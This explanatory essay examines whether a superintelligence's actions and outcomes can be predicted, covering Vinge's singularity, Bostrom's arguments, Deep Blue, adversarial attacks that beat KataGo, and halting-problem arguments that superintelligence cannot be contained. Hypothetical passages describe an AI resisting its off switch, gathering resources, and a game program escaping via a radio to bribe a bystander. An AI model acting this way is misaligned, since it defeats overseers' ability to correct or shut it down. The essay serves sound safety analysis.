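# Can a superintelligence be anticipated? The arguments that it will be too fast or too unlike humans, and how they have been assessed

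## What is being claimed, and who claims it?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Writers have speculated about such machines since at least the 1960s, and for much of that time they have disagreed about whether people could anticipate what one would do. Some say nobody could, because a superintelligence would act too fast for people to follow, think in ways no human mind does, or be smarter than whoever was trying to predict it. Others answer that people anticipate others smarter than themselves every day, at least in outline. The dispute affects practical decisions, because a company or government preparing for superintelligence has to assume it knows something about what is coming.

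Anticipating an AI is the job of its overseers, meaning the people and institutions responsible for it and the tools they use to watch it. Most leading AI systems today run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm runs the model on vast numbers of examples and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the output. Because engineers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend, requires research as well as careful programming.

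### Five things to predict, three reasons to fail

Anyone who calls an AI unpredictable has to say which part of its conduct they mean, because some parts can be predicted when others can't. A visitor taking a taxi to her hotel in an unfamiliar city doesn't know whether the driver will turn left at the next lights (a single action), or whether he will take the ring road or the back streets (the means). At rush hour, she doesn't know when she will arrive either (the timing). But she is fairly sure that he is trying to take her to the hotel (the goal), since he wants his fare, and so she is also fairly sure that she will end up there (the final outcome).

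An overseer can likewise know an AI's goals without knowing its actions, or know how things will end without knowing when. But the five are not fully independent. Suppose the driver actually plans to stop in a quiet street and steal the passenger's luggage. Then she is wrong about the goal, and therefore about the outcome, even if she guessed the next three turns correctly.

A taxi passenger might be unable to predict what the taxi will do for three reasons. First, the driver may know the city when she doesn't, which corresponds to an AI that is smarter than its overseers. Second, she may know the city well, but the driver goes so fast that each turn is over before she can object. Slowing down would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help a passenger who doesn't know the city. Third, the taxi may be driverless and brake hard for a plastic bag. Even if it knows the streets no better than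 she does and goes no faster than other cars, it works differently from a human driver, so her experience of human drivers is a poor guide to it.

Writers on superintelligence often give three reasons together for doubting that it can be anticipated: it will be smarter than humans, it will be faster, and its mind will be unlike ours. Each could be true without the others, and each would present overseers with a different problem.

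### From Good to Vinge

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Intelligence explosion" now refers to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very quickly. Good was writing about capability and pace, and he did not claim that the result would be unknowable. He thought the machine itself might be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

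The claim about prediction owes more to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong quotes his account of how he came to it. He had written "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with an artificially enhanced mind. He thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first enhanced human, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own, and that it would also arise in human history when such an intelligence came into being and extrapolation broke down.

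Campbell's remark was about writing fiction, and it is narrower than the conclusion Vinge drew from it. An author of ordinary intelligence can write that a far smarter character wins, but he cannot supply that character's ideas, because he would have to think of them first.

Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such an intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their old models. He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, were perhaps the first to feel its effect. More and more, they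 felt "an opaque wall across the future". People often credit the phrase "event horizon" to this essay, but another writer applied it to Vinge's view years later.

The essay also separates speed from intelligence. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to offer that happened to set him free. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, because the prisoner has an ordinary mind that runs faster than his masters' minds. Strong superhumanity would be more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity, but conceded that it was hard to say precisely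 what it would be like. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later made a related point about growth, that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent.

Vinge predicted a good deal, even though he described the future as hidden behind an opaque wall. He gave dates for the singularity and argued that competition between nations and firms would make it impossible to prevent, that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail, and that human extinction was one possible result. Nick Bostrom also gave a timeframe in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. These early writers were most willing to commit themselves on timing, which one might expect to be the hardest thing to foresee.

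### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to find out how much of this Vinge meant literally. He invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. A two-week open discussion followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. An anthology later reprinted a selection of the comments under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

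Bostrom, a philosopher, was one of the thirteen. He complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things: Verticality (technology starts to advance extremely fast), Superintelligence (somebody creates minds greater than human ones) and Unpredictability (people cannot see past that point). Vinge seemed to believe in all three together. But technology might take off and superhuman minds appear, with results that people had foreseen rather well. Bostrom regarded whether to call that a singularity as a purely verbal question, and wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

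Bostrom had a more substantial objection to Unpredictability, which he thought a very strong claim. It implies that people know little about the world after the singularity and could not learn more. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not tell what any present action would lead to. Bostrom thought some prediction was possible. He argued that humans will create the first superintelligence, so it should share their values unless they make a serious mistake, and that a system with that much power will tend to shape the world to fit its values. Anyone who knows those values therefore knows roughly how things will end up. He allowed that the details might be too hard to compute, and that nobody today might be able to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. People could still make useful predictions about posthuman minds even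 if, in that sense, those minds were as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish.

The qualification "unless they make a serious mistake" matters a great deal, because Bostrom predicts the outcome from the system's goals, and overseers who do not know those goals cannot do the same. His argument does show that Unpredictability does not follow merely from the existence of a superintelligence. But whether people will actually be able to make such predictions depends largely on alignment.

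Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison on different grounds. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. A creature that can think abstractly at all should be able to understand a higher mind in general terms, if slowly.

Vinge replied that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a human-level machine at all, whereas most of these critics had attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's argument, only intuitions. He was prepared to defend only what he called the mild form of his claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of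 a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and the rest is extraordinarily good intuition.

He also explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, for the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. This is a much weaker claim than an opaque wall, because it implies that what lies beyond can still be described. Yet when others on the list proposed "horizon" as a better word, Vinge resisted because it sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, to which human minds had managed to adapt. He seems never to have settled exactly how strong a claim he wanted to make.

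Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, welcomed the restatement, writing that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and then questioned the timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge seemed to be saying that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson could find no analysis to support that beyond the idea that progress speeds up when processors do. He thought history was evidence against this idea, because progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains got no faster, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

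Nine days later Hanson was less content, after Vinge had sent the list a summary that repeated the mild claim and said it left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. In a complaint that Michael Lorrey (1998) quoted on the list the same day, Hanson said that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a fair worry, since the mild claim is easy to accept partly because it has so little content. Vinge did not specify whether people would understand less about the machines' methods, their goals or the world they would bring about, and the claim could easily be true of some of these and not others.

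### The two versions

The strong claim got its usual name from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI alignment. He called one school the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no signal can return, and named Vinge as its advocate. Its moderate form is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong form, the event horizon thesis, is that the future after their arrival is "absolutely unpredictable", meaning that people can predict nothing useful about it.

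An entry on LessWrong gives the usual argument that a superintelligence is unpredictable. If you could always predict what it would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not. The entry notes that this only rules out predicting everything, and that someone who knows the machine's goals may still be able to say that it will probably achieve them. In the same way, a taxi passenger can expect to reach the hotel without being able to predict the next turn.

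People who include unpredictability in their definition of the Singularity do not always keep to the strong thesis. *What is the Singularity?*, by the futurist group Transpolitica, includes it but then argues that we can still expect profound changes and should act urgently because of them. That is a prediction about the world after superintelligence, and a useful one if it is true. In practice, it puts the group much closer to Vinge's weaker claim of 1998.

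In the 2025 and 2026 debate, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of human extinction, reject the event horizon thesis because they expect a superintelligence's methods to surprise people, but not its success. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, is nearer to the weaker claim in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he emphasizes goals. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that people cannot assume such a mind "adheres to human principles by default". The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, who compares people with ants, comes closest to the strong version. Hanson and Bostrom had both rejected the strong version by 1998, and Hanson did not contest the weaker one, mainly because he found so little in it to dispute.

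## If its moves cannot be predicted, can the outcome be?

The event horizon thesis rests on the assumption that if people cannot predict a superintelligence's actions, they cannot predict the outcome either. Chess is a good test of that assumption. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov and could not have predicted its next move in a hard position, but they could predict with good reason that it would beat nearly anyone.

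### Why a weaker player cannot call every move

Suppose an amateur could predict Deep Blue's move in every position. Against a grandmaster, she could make whatever move Deep Blue would make in her place, and so play as well as Deep Blue. An amateur does not play that well, so she cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

This is Vinge's Principle: whoever could predict every action of a smarter agent in a domain would be as capable as that agent there. The usual statement, in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, covers only domains too complicated for perfect play, and only predictions that people make without a machine's help. (Arbital was a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment.)

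The amateur may still predict most of Deep Blue's moves, since some are the only legal move and others are obvious recaptures. A few wrong predictions per game could be enough to account for the difference in strength.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that someone with pencil and paper could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations and so predict its moves exactly. In principle this is true, though the reader admitted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce a second of its search. The objection does not refute the principle, because a person who did all this would also be playing exactly as well as Deep Blue. It does show that what stops the amateur is the cost of the calculation. (Undecidability results, which concern what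 no procedure can work out however long it runs, are a separate matter.)

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

As a chess program gets stronger, the amateur becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This combination, called Vingean uncertainty, sounds contradictory because the moves determine the result.

White has 20 legal opening moves in chess, and an amateur who has no idea how Deep Blue opens might give each a 5% chance. A hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, picks every move at random, using her forecast for Deep Blue as the odds. It therefore plays each opening move with a probability of 5%. Her forecast of the next move is always the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue easily.

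The difference lies in what a move tells her once she has seen it. Suppose the program gives up a bishop for no reason she can see. If RandomBlue did it, the move is probably as bad as it looks, because the lottery just happened to land on it. If Deep Blue did it, the program compared the sacrifice with the alternatives and rated it best, so she should suspect that she has missed something. Her forecast of the result adds up over all the possible moves *m*:

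P(program wins) = Σ P(program plays *m*) × P(program wins, given that it played *m*)

The first factor is the same for both programs. The second is much higher for Deep Blue, because its choice of *m* is evidence that *m* is good, and because it will choose its later moves well too.

Someone with unlimited computing power could not reasonably hold both beliefs. She would follow every line of play to its end and see that a program that moved according to her forecasts would lose. She would also see how good each move was, and would stop giving them all 5%. A real person cannot do this, because there are 400 ways for the two sides to make one move each and 197,281 ways for them to make two each, and a game usually lasts for dozens. She cannot work out which move is best, but she knows how strong Deep Blue is, so she can reasonably be unsure of the next move and confident about the result.

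The Elo rating system, which chess organizations use to rank players, gives a rough idea of how confident one can be that the stronger player will win. If *D* is the gap between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 750 points this is about 1.3%, equivalent to drawing one game in 38 and losing the rest. The figure is illustrative. The listed ratings of the best engines and the best humans differ by several hundred points, but the two groups earn their ratings against different opponents, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

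### What the forecast needs

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal. They could also take for granted that chess is hard enough for better play to improve the odds of winning, and that Deep Blue was stronger than its opponents in nearly every kind of position those opponents could bring about. A forecast about a superintelligence needs the same three assumptions, and each has to be justified.

Predicting the outcome requires knowing the system's goal. If somebody had secretly changed Deep Blue so that it aimed to lose, the forecast that it would win would have been exactly wrong, and the more capable the program, the more reliably wrong the forecast. Under Vingean uncertainty, overseers who do not know what goal a system got from training can predict only that it will probably achieve that goal.

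People can still predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. An honest taxi driver and a thief, for example, both need fuel. Similarly, if explorers found a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables, they could guess that its builders needed to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the machine or the electricity was for.

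In AI the standard example is the off switch. A system pursuing almost any goal in the world will do worse at it if somebody turns the system off, so it has a reason to prevent that. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, this forecast depends on whether the system knows that it runs on hardware people can switch off, and whether it can plan backwards, across different subjects, from a result it wants to the actions that would bring it about. Such forecasts are useful but coarse, because "it will try to keep running and to gather resources" is compatible with a very wide range of outcomes. The forecast may also be false of a system with a small, quickly finished task, or of one whose makers have successfully trained it to accept being switched off.

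How much greater intelligence helps also depends on the domain. Tic-tac-toe is so simple that anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. People can hold every possible strategy in mind, so a smarter player has nothing new to find. Cognitive uncontainability means that an observer cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. Arbital's entry on advanced agents says this is to be expected in "rich" domains, where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. A domain can fail to be rich because people have already exhausted it, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard. If a problem has one excellent solution among countless equally useless ones, with no hints about where to look, a superintelligence may do no better than a person.

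A simple game also offers safety only while the system stays inside it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is silly, but the point is fair, because the world around a simple game is still complex.

The same entry describes strong uncontainability, in which people would not recognize the solution even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house by running river water over the walls, but he would not see from a sketch why an air conditioner should work, because he would lack the physics. Strong uncontainability makes it hard to set an upper limit on what a system could achieve, which is a problem for any overseer who hopes to rely on such a limit.

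The most famous surprise in Go came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played its 37th move of a game against the champion Lee Sedol in a place that centuries of Go wisdom advised against. AlphaGo won the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems finding unexpected solutions, offers the move as evidence that training by reward can discover strategies with no human precedent. Go players did not foresee the move, but they knew all the rules of the game and could understand the move afterwards. They have since studied it and learned from it, much as grandmasters have learned some chess concepts from the later program AlphaZero.

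Surprising people also doesn't prove that an agent is better than they are. The entry on uncontainability points out that an AI may be unpredictable because it searches a part of the domain that people rarely explore, even though it is less competent than they are overall. One Go program fits this description almost perfectly.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own turns. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to a position, but had no access to the network's weights.

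Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, the adversary lost all of its next thousand games.

So the researchers repeated the training against the repaired version. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

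This adversary is bad at Go. Human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who in turn beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent a circle like this, because each player has a single rating and a higher rating always means better prospects, whoever the opponent is. A forecaster who relied on ratings would have been badly wrong about the adversary's games against KataGo.

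One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned the trick. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, in case the old design was to blame. The table shows how often attackers won. "Positions searched" is how far the defending program looks ahead before each move.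 Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's December 2023 network becomes superhuman at 64. Researchers trained or retrained an attacker for each defender, except in the second row, which reuses the attacker from the first.

| Defending program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
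| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, with more such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each defence against a known attack worked well until researchers trained a new attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid after a short explanation. A different kind of attack led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for nothing, and it lost 91% of games this way when it searched 512 positions.

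Someone who expects a superintelligence to win could reply that the defences did help. An attacker trained nearly from scratch against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. They also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

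A better reply is that KataGo is fixed and cannot learn from repeated losses, while a superintelligence presumably could. This is reasonable, but the forecast that the superintelligence will win then rests on its having no weakness that a weaker opponent could find and use before it adapts, rather than on its being much stronger on average. The absence of such a weakness is harder to measure than average strength. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the ring before they did.

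### How much of a head start is enough?

Chess engines offer a different test, because strong players can play them with a head start. At "knight odds", for example, the engine starts without one of its knights. It would lose to a perfect opponent, so it wins only if its advantage in skill outweighs the missing piece.

Humans used to do reasonably well against chess engines that started with a small material handicap. According to a post in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, a thread on the chess forum TalkChess, the grandmaster Jordan van Foreest beat the engine Stockfish 2 to 1 in 2020, with Stockfish starting two pawns down. Volunteers on the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero then trained versions of it for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela, starting without a knight, won 14 games, drew two and lost two in a match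 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess, did little better. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports that he lost 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. Both matches were blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Nakamura had expected the extra material to make more of a difference at rook odds. He drew a match at queen odds, which was played even faster.

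Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that its odds bots, which start with fewer pieces than their opponents, had played over a million games by December 2025, and that a human with an extra queen needed to be close to international master strength (one title below grandmaster) to break even in blitz. *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games against strong players when it started without its queen and they started without a knight. The organizer then allowed more thinking time.

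These results depend heavily on the time limit. Leela's developers found that odds play widens the already large gap between people's results in blitz and in slow games, so the blitz scores overstate how large a disadvantage skill alone can overcome. Leela's wins also depend on human mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explained that in odds games keeping up the tension is much more important than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances.

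Writers on superintelligence sometimes extend the idea of a head start beyond board games. Arbital's entry on advanced agents goes from a Go program that gives the best human two stones to an AI that defeats the world's combined armed forces, given a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour start. The chess results support the general idea, since superior skill can overcome a material disadvantage most players would have thought decisive. But people know how much an extra rook helps against Leela only because they have played a great many games. Nobody has comparable experience of how much a protein synthesizer would help against an army, so the analogy does not show who would win.

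### Does intelligence keep paying off over long periods?

Chess and Go are also unusual because nothing outside the board affects the game. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that this makes games a poor guide to an AI's advantage in the world. They drew a comparison with weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model is far better than a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather but hardly better than the seasonal average at predicting a day several months ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they make the forecast unreliable. If business, politics and war are similar, a more intelligent planner has a large advantage in the short run, but it shrinks as the plan gets longer.

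Barak and Edelman added that people will have their own AI tools for short-term work. These tools would give people most of the short-term advantages of an AI with long-term goals. The AI's remaining advantage would be in long-term planning, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least.

A defender of the forecast can answer that an agent does not have to predict the distant future to reach a distant goal. A sailor cannot forecast next week's gusts, but she can still reach port by correcting her course each time one hits. Small short-run advantages can also add up, as they do in chess. And, as the instrumental convergence argument holds, some aims, such as acquiring money or computing power, are useful however events turn out.

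These answers show that chaos alone does not remove the advantage. They are weaker against the point about tools, because the people opposing the AI can also correct course. How much that helps them depends on whether their tools are nearly as good as the AI and whether they can trust those tools. If Barak and Edelman are right, Vingean uncertainty applies less to long-range outcomes than to chess games. People would be less sure that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, but no better able to foresee what would happen instead.

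### What people thought they could predict in 1998

Some commenters in Hanson's symposium tried to identify what could still be predicted. Bostrom turned his values-based argument into what he called the "track hypothesis". He suggested listing the values that the most influential people could plausibly hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each set of values gives one track, which ends in the state of the world that would best satisfy those values. There would be fairly few tracks, and people could describe them in advance without knowing which one would come about.

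This forecast resembles the one about Deep Blue, but it starts from a list of possible goals instead of a known goal, so it works only if the real goal is on the list. Bostrom argued that intelligence would not correct a mistaken goal, because a superintelligence could devote itself to filling the universe with park benches. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one like that. But training a system on examples may give it a goal that nobody chose, and that goal may not be on anyone's list.

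Some of his other forecasts did not depend on the list. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that, if several superintelligences were competing, some of their behavior would be predictable from economic reasoning. These are early examples of predicting an agent's behavior from the means that most goals require. Hal Finney (1998), a contributor to the Extropians mailing list, made the more modest claim that even if people are like ants to these minds, ants can predict some of what humans do.

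The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for limits that would apply to any mind. He pointed out that a prediction does not have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, people had good grounds for thinking Bill Clinton would very likely beat Bob Dole, though they could not be sure. By that standard, ruling out possibilities counts as predicting, and physics gives grounds for ruling out some things a superintelligence might do. If special relativity is right, the ability to send signals faster than light would also make it possible to send messages into the past, so a superintelligence almost certainly cannot do either.

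Nielsen also thought that people could discover more such limits without waiting for new physics. In 1982 researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

His other source of limits was computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes. One problem, Succinct Circuit Value, asks for the output of an enormous circuit given only a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in general, and even modest cases could demand more time and memory than anyone could supply. (Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, where most experts would expect it to hold but nobody has a proof.)

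Vinge recalled having suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were unattainable, but he still thought extreme successes were possible.

Limits of this kind are the most secure predictions anyone has made about superintelligence, because they do not depend on its goals or on how its mind works. But they are very loose. An overseer who knows that an AI cannot send signals faster than light can infer almost nothing from this about what it will do in a data centre next week. Nielsen himself was not sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and he noted that such forecasts are hard enough for existing society.

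## Is there a proof that its behaviour cannot be predicted?

Nielsen used the theory of computation to predict limits on what a superintelligence could do. Others have used it, along with logic, to argue that overseers cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, and two published papers claim to prove something like this.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His proof has five steps:

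1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This proof restates Vinge's Principle and has the same limit. Step 3 follows only if the person predicts every decision, so the proof rules out only perfect prediction. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* accurately refers to predicting "All Actions". Yampolskiy also accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps it will take.

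He nonetheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but this doesn't follow. To know that a system is safe, an overseer only needs to know that its action won't be harmful, not which action it will take. An amateur could not predict Deep Blue's next move but could be sure it would be legal, because the program chose only among legal moves.

A defender of Yampolskiy could answer that nobody has a list of harmful actions like the list of illegal chess moves, and that a single surprise from a very capable system might be disastrous. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that the more capable a system is, the more precisely people must predict its goals or actions to keep it safe. These arguments may well be right, but they concern the stakes and the difficulty of defining harm, and the proof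 does not support them.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar argument about people in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. In his words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who predicted a discovery in full detail would already have made it. Popper thought this limit also applied to a calculating machine predicting its own future results.

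If this kind of argument makes a superintelligence unpredictable, it makes human science unpredictable too, yet people routinely plan for science. When the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, physicists did not know the mass of the Higgs boson, but they had strong reasons to expect that they would either find the particle or learn that something was wrong with the standard theory. Popper himself accepted that some social prediction was possible, and that economists, for example, could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions.

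### The halting problem

The second proof uses a famous result about computers. Some programs eventually halt, such as one that counts from 1 to 10, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 with no upper limit. The halting problem is to find a method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might halt the next day.

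Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had one, called `halts`. Then a programmer could write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Here `contrary` takes the text of a program *p*, uses `halts` to predict whether *p* would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. Either way, `halts` is wrong about at least one program. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single method answers every case correctly in a finite time.

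In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every other question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no method can determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. For example, no general method can determine whether a program will ever print the word "yes". The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines.

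### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to safety. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, `harm`, that decides whether a given program with a given input will harm anyone. To show that no such procedure exists, they use a two-line program:

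```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm_humans()
```

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose `harm` gives the right answer in a finite time for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Running *T* on *I* is harmless in itself, because it happens in isolation from the outside world.
3. So `halt_harm` harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise never reaches its second line.
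4. Anyone who applied `harm` to `halt_harm` would therefore learn whether *T* halts on *I*.
5. Turing proved that no method can do this for every *T* and *I*, so `harm` cannot exist.
6. A superintelligence can run any program on any input, so no algorithm can solve the containment problem for it.

Steps 1 to 5 are sound and are a special case of Rice's theorem. Step 6 rests on an extra assumption, which Alfonseca and colleagues state openly. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes that assumption, arguing that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, given enough time, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and nobody concludes from this ability that they are unpredictable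 in principle.

This reply is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI systems routinely write and run programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code whether each may run. One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute it since the eighteenth century.

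An overseer can still refuse to run any program she cannot verify as harmless. This policy would stop every harmful program, but also some harmless ones. The theorem does not rule it out, because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping every harmful program while allowing every harmless one. They also accept that approximate solutions with a small error rate are possible.

### Checking a particular program

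CSER mainly objects that undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

Much larger programs have proofs too. In 2009 researchers at the Australian institute NICTA completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core consisted of about 8,700 lines of C code. A computer checked the proof, which took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. The researchers assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly, and they did not prove that the specification covers everything users care about.

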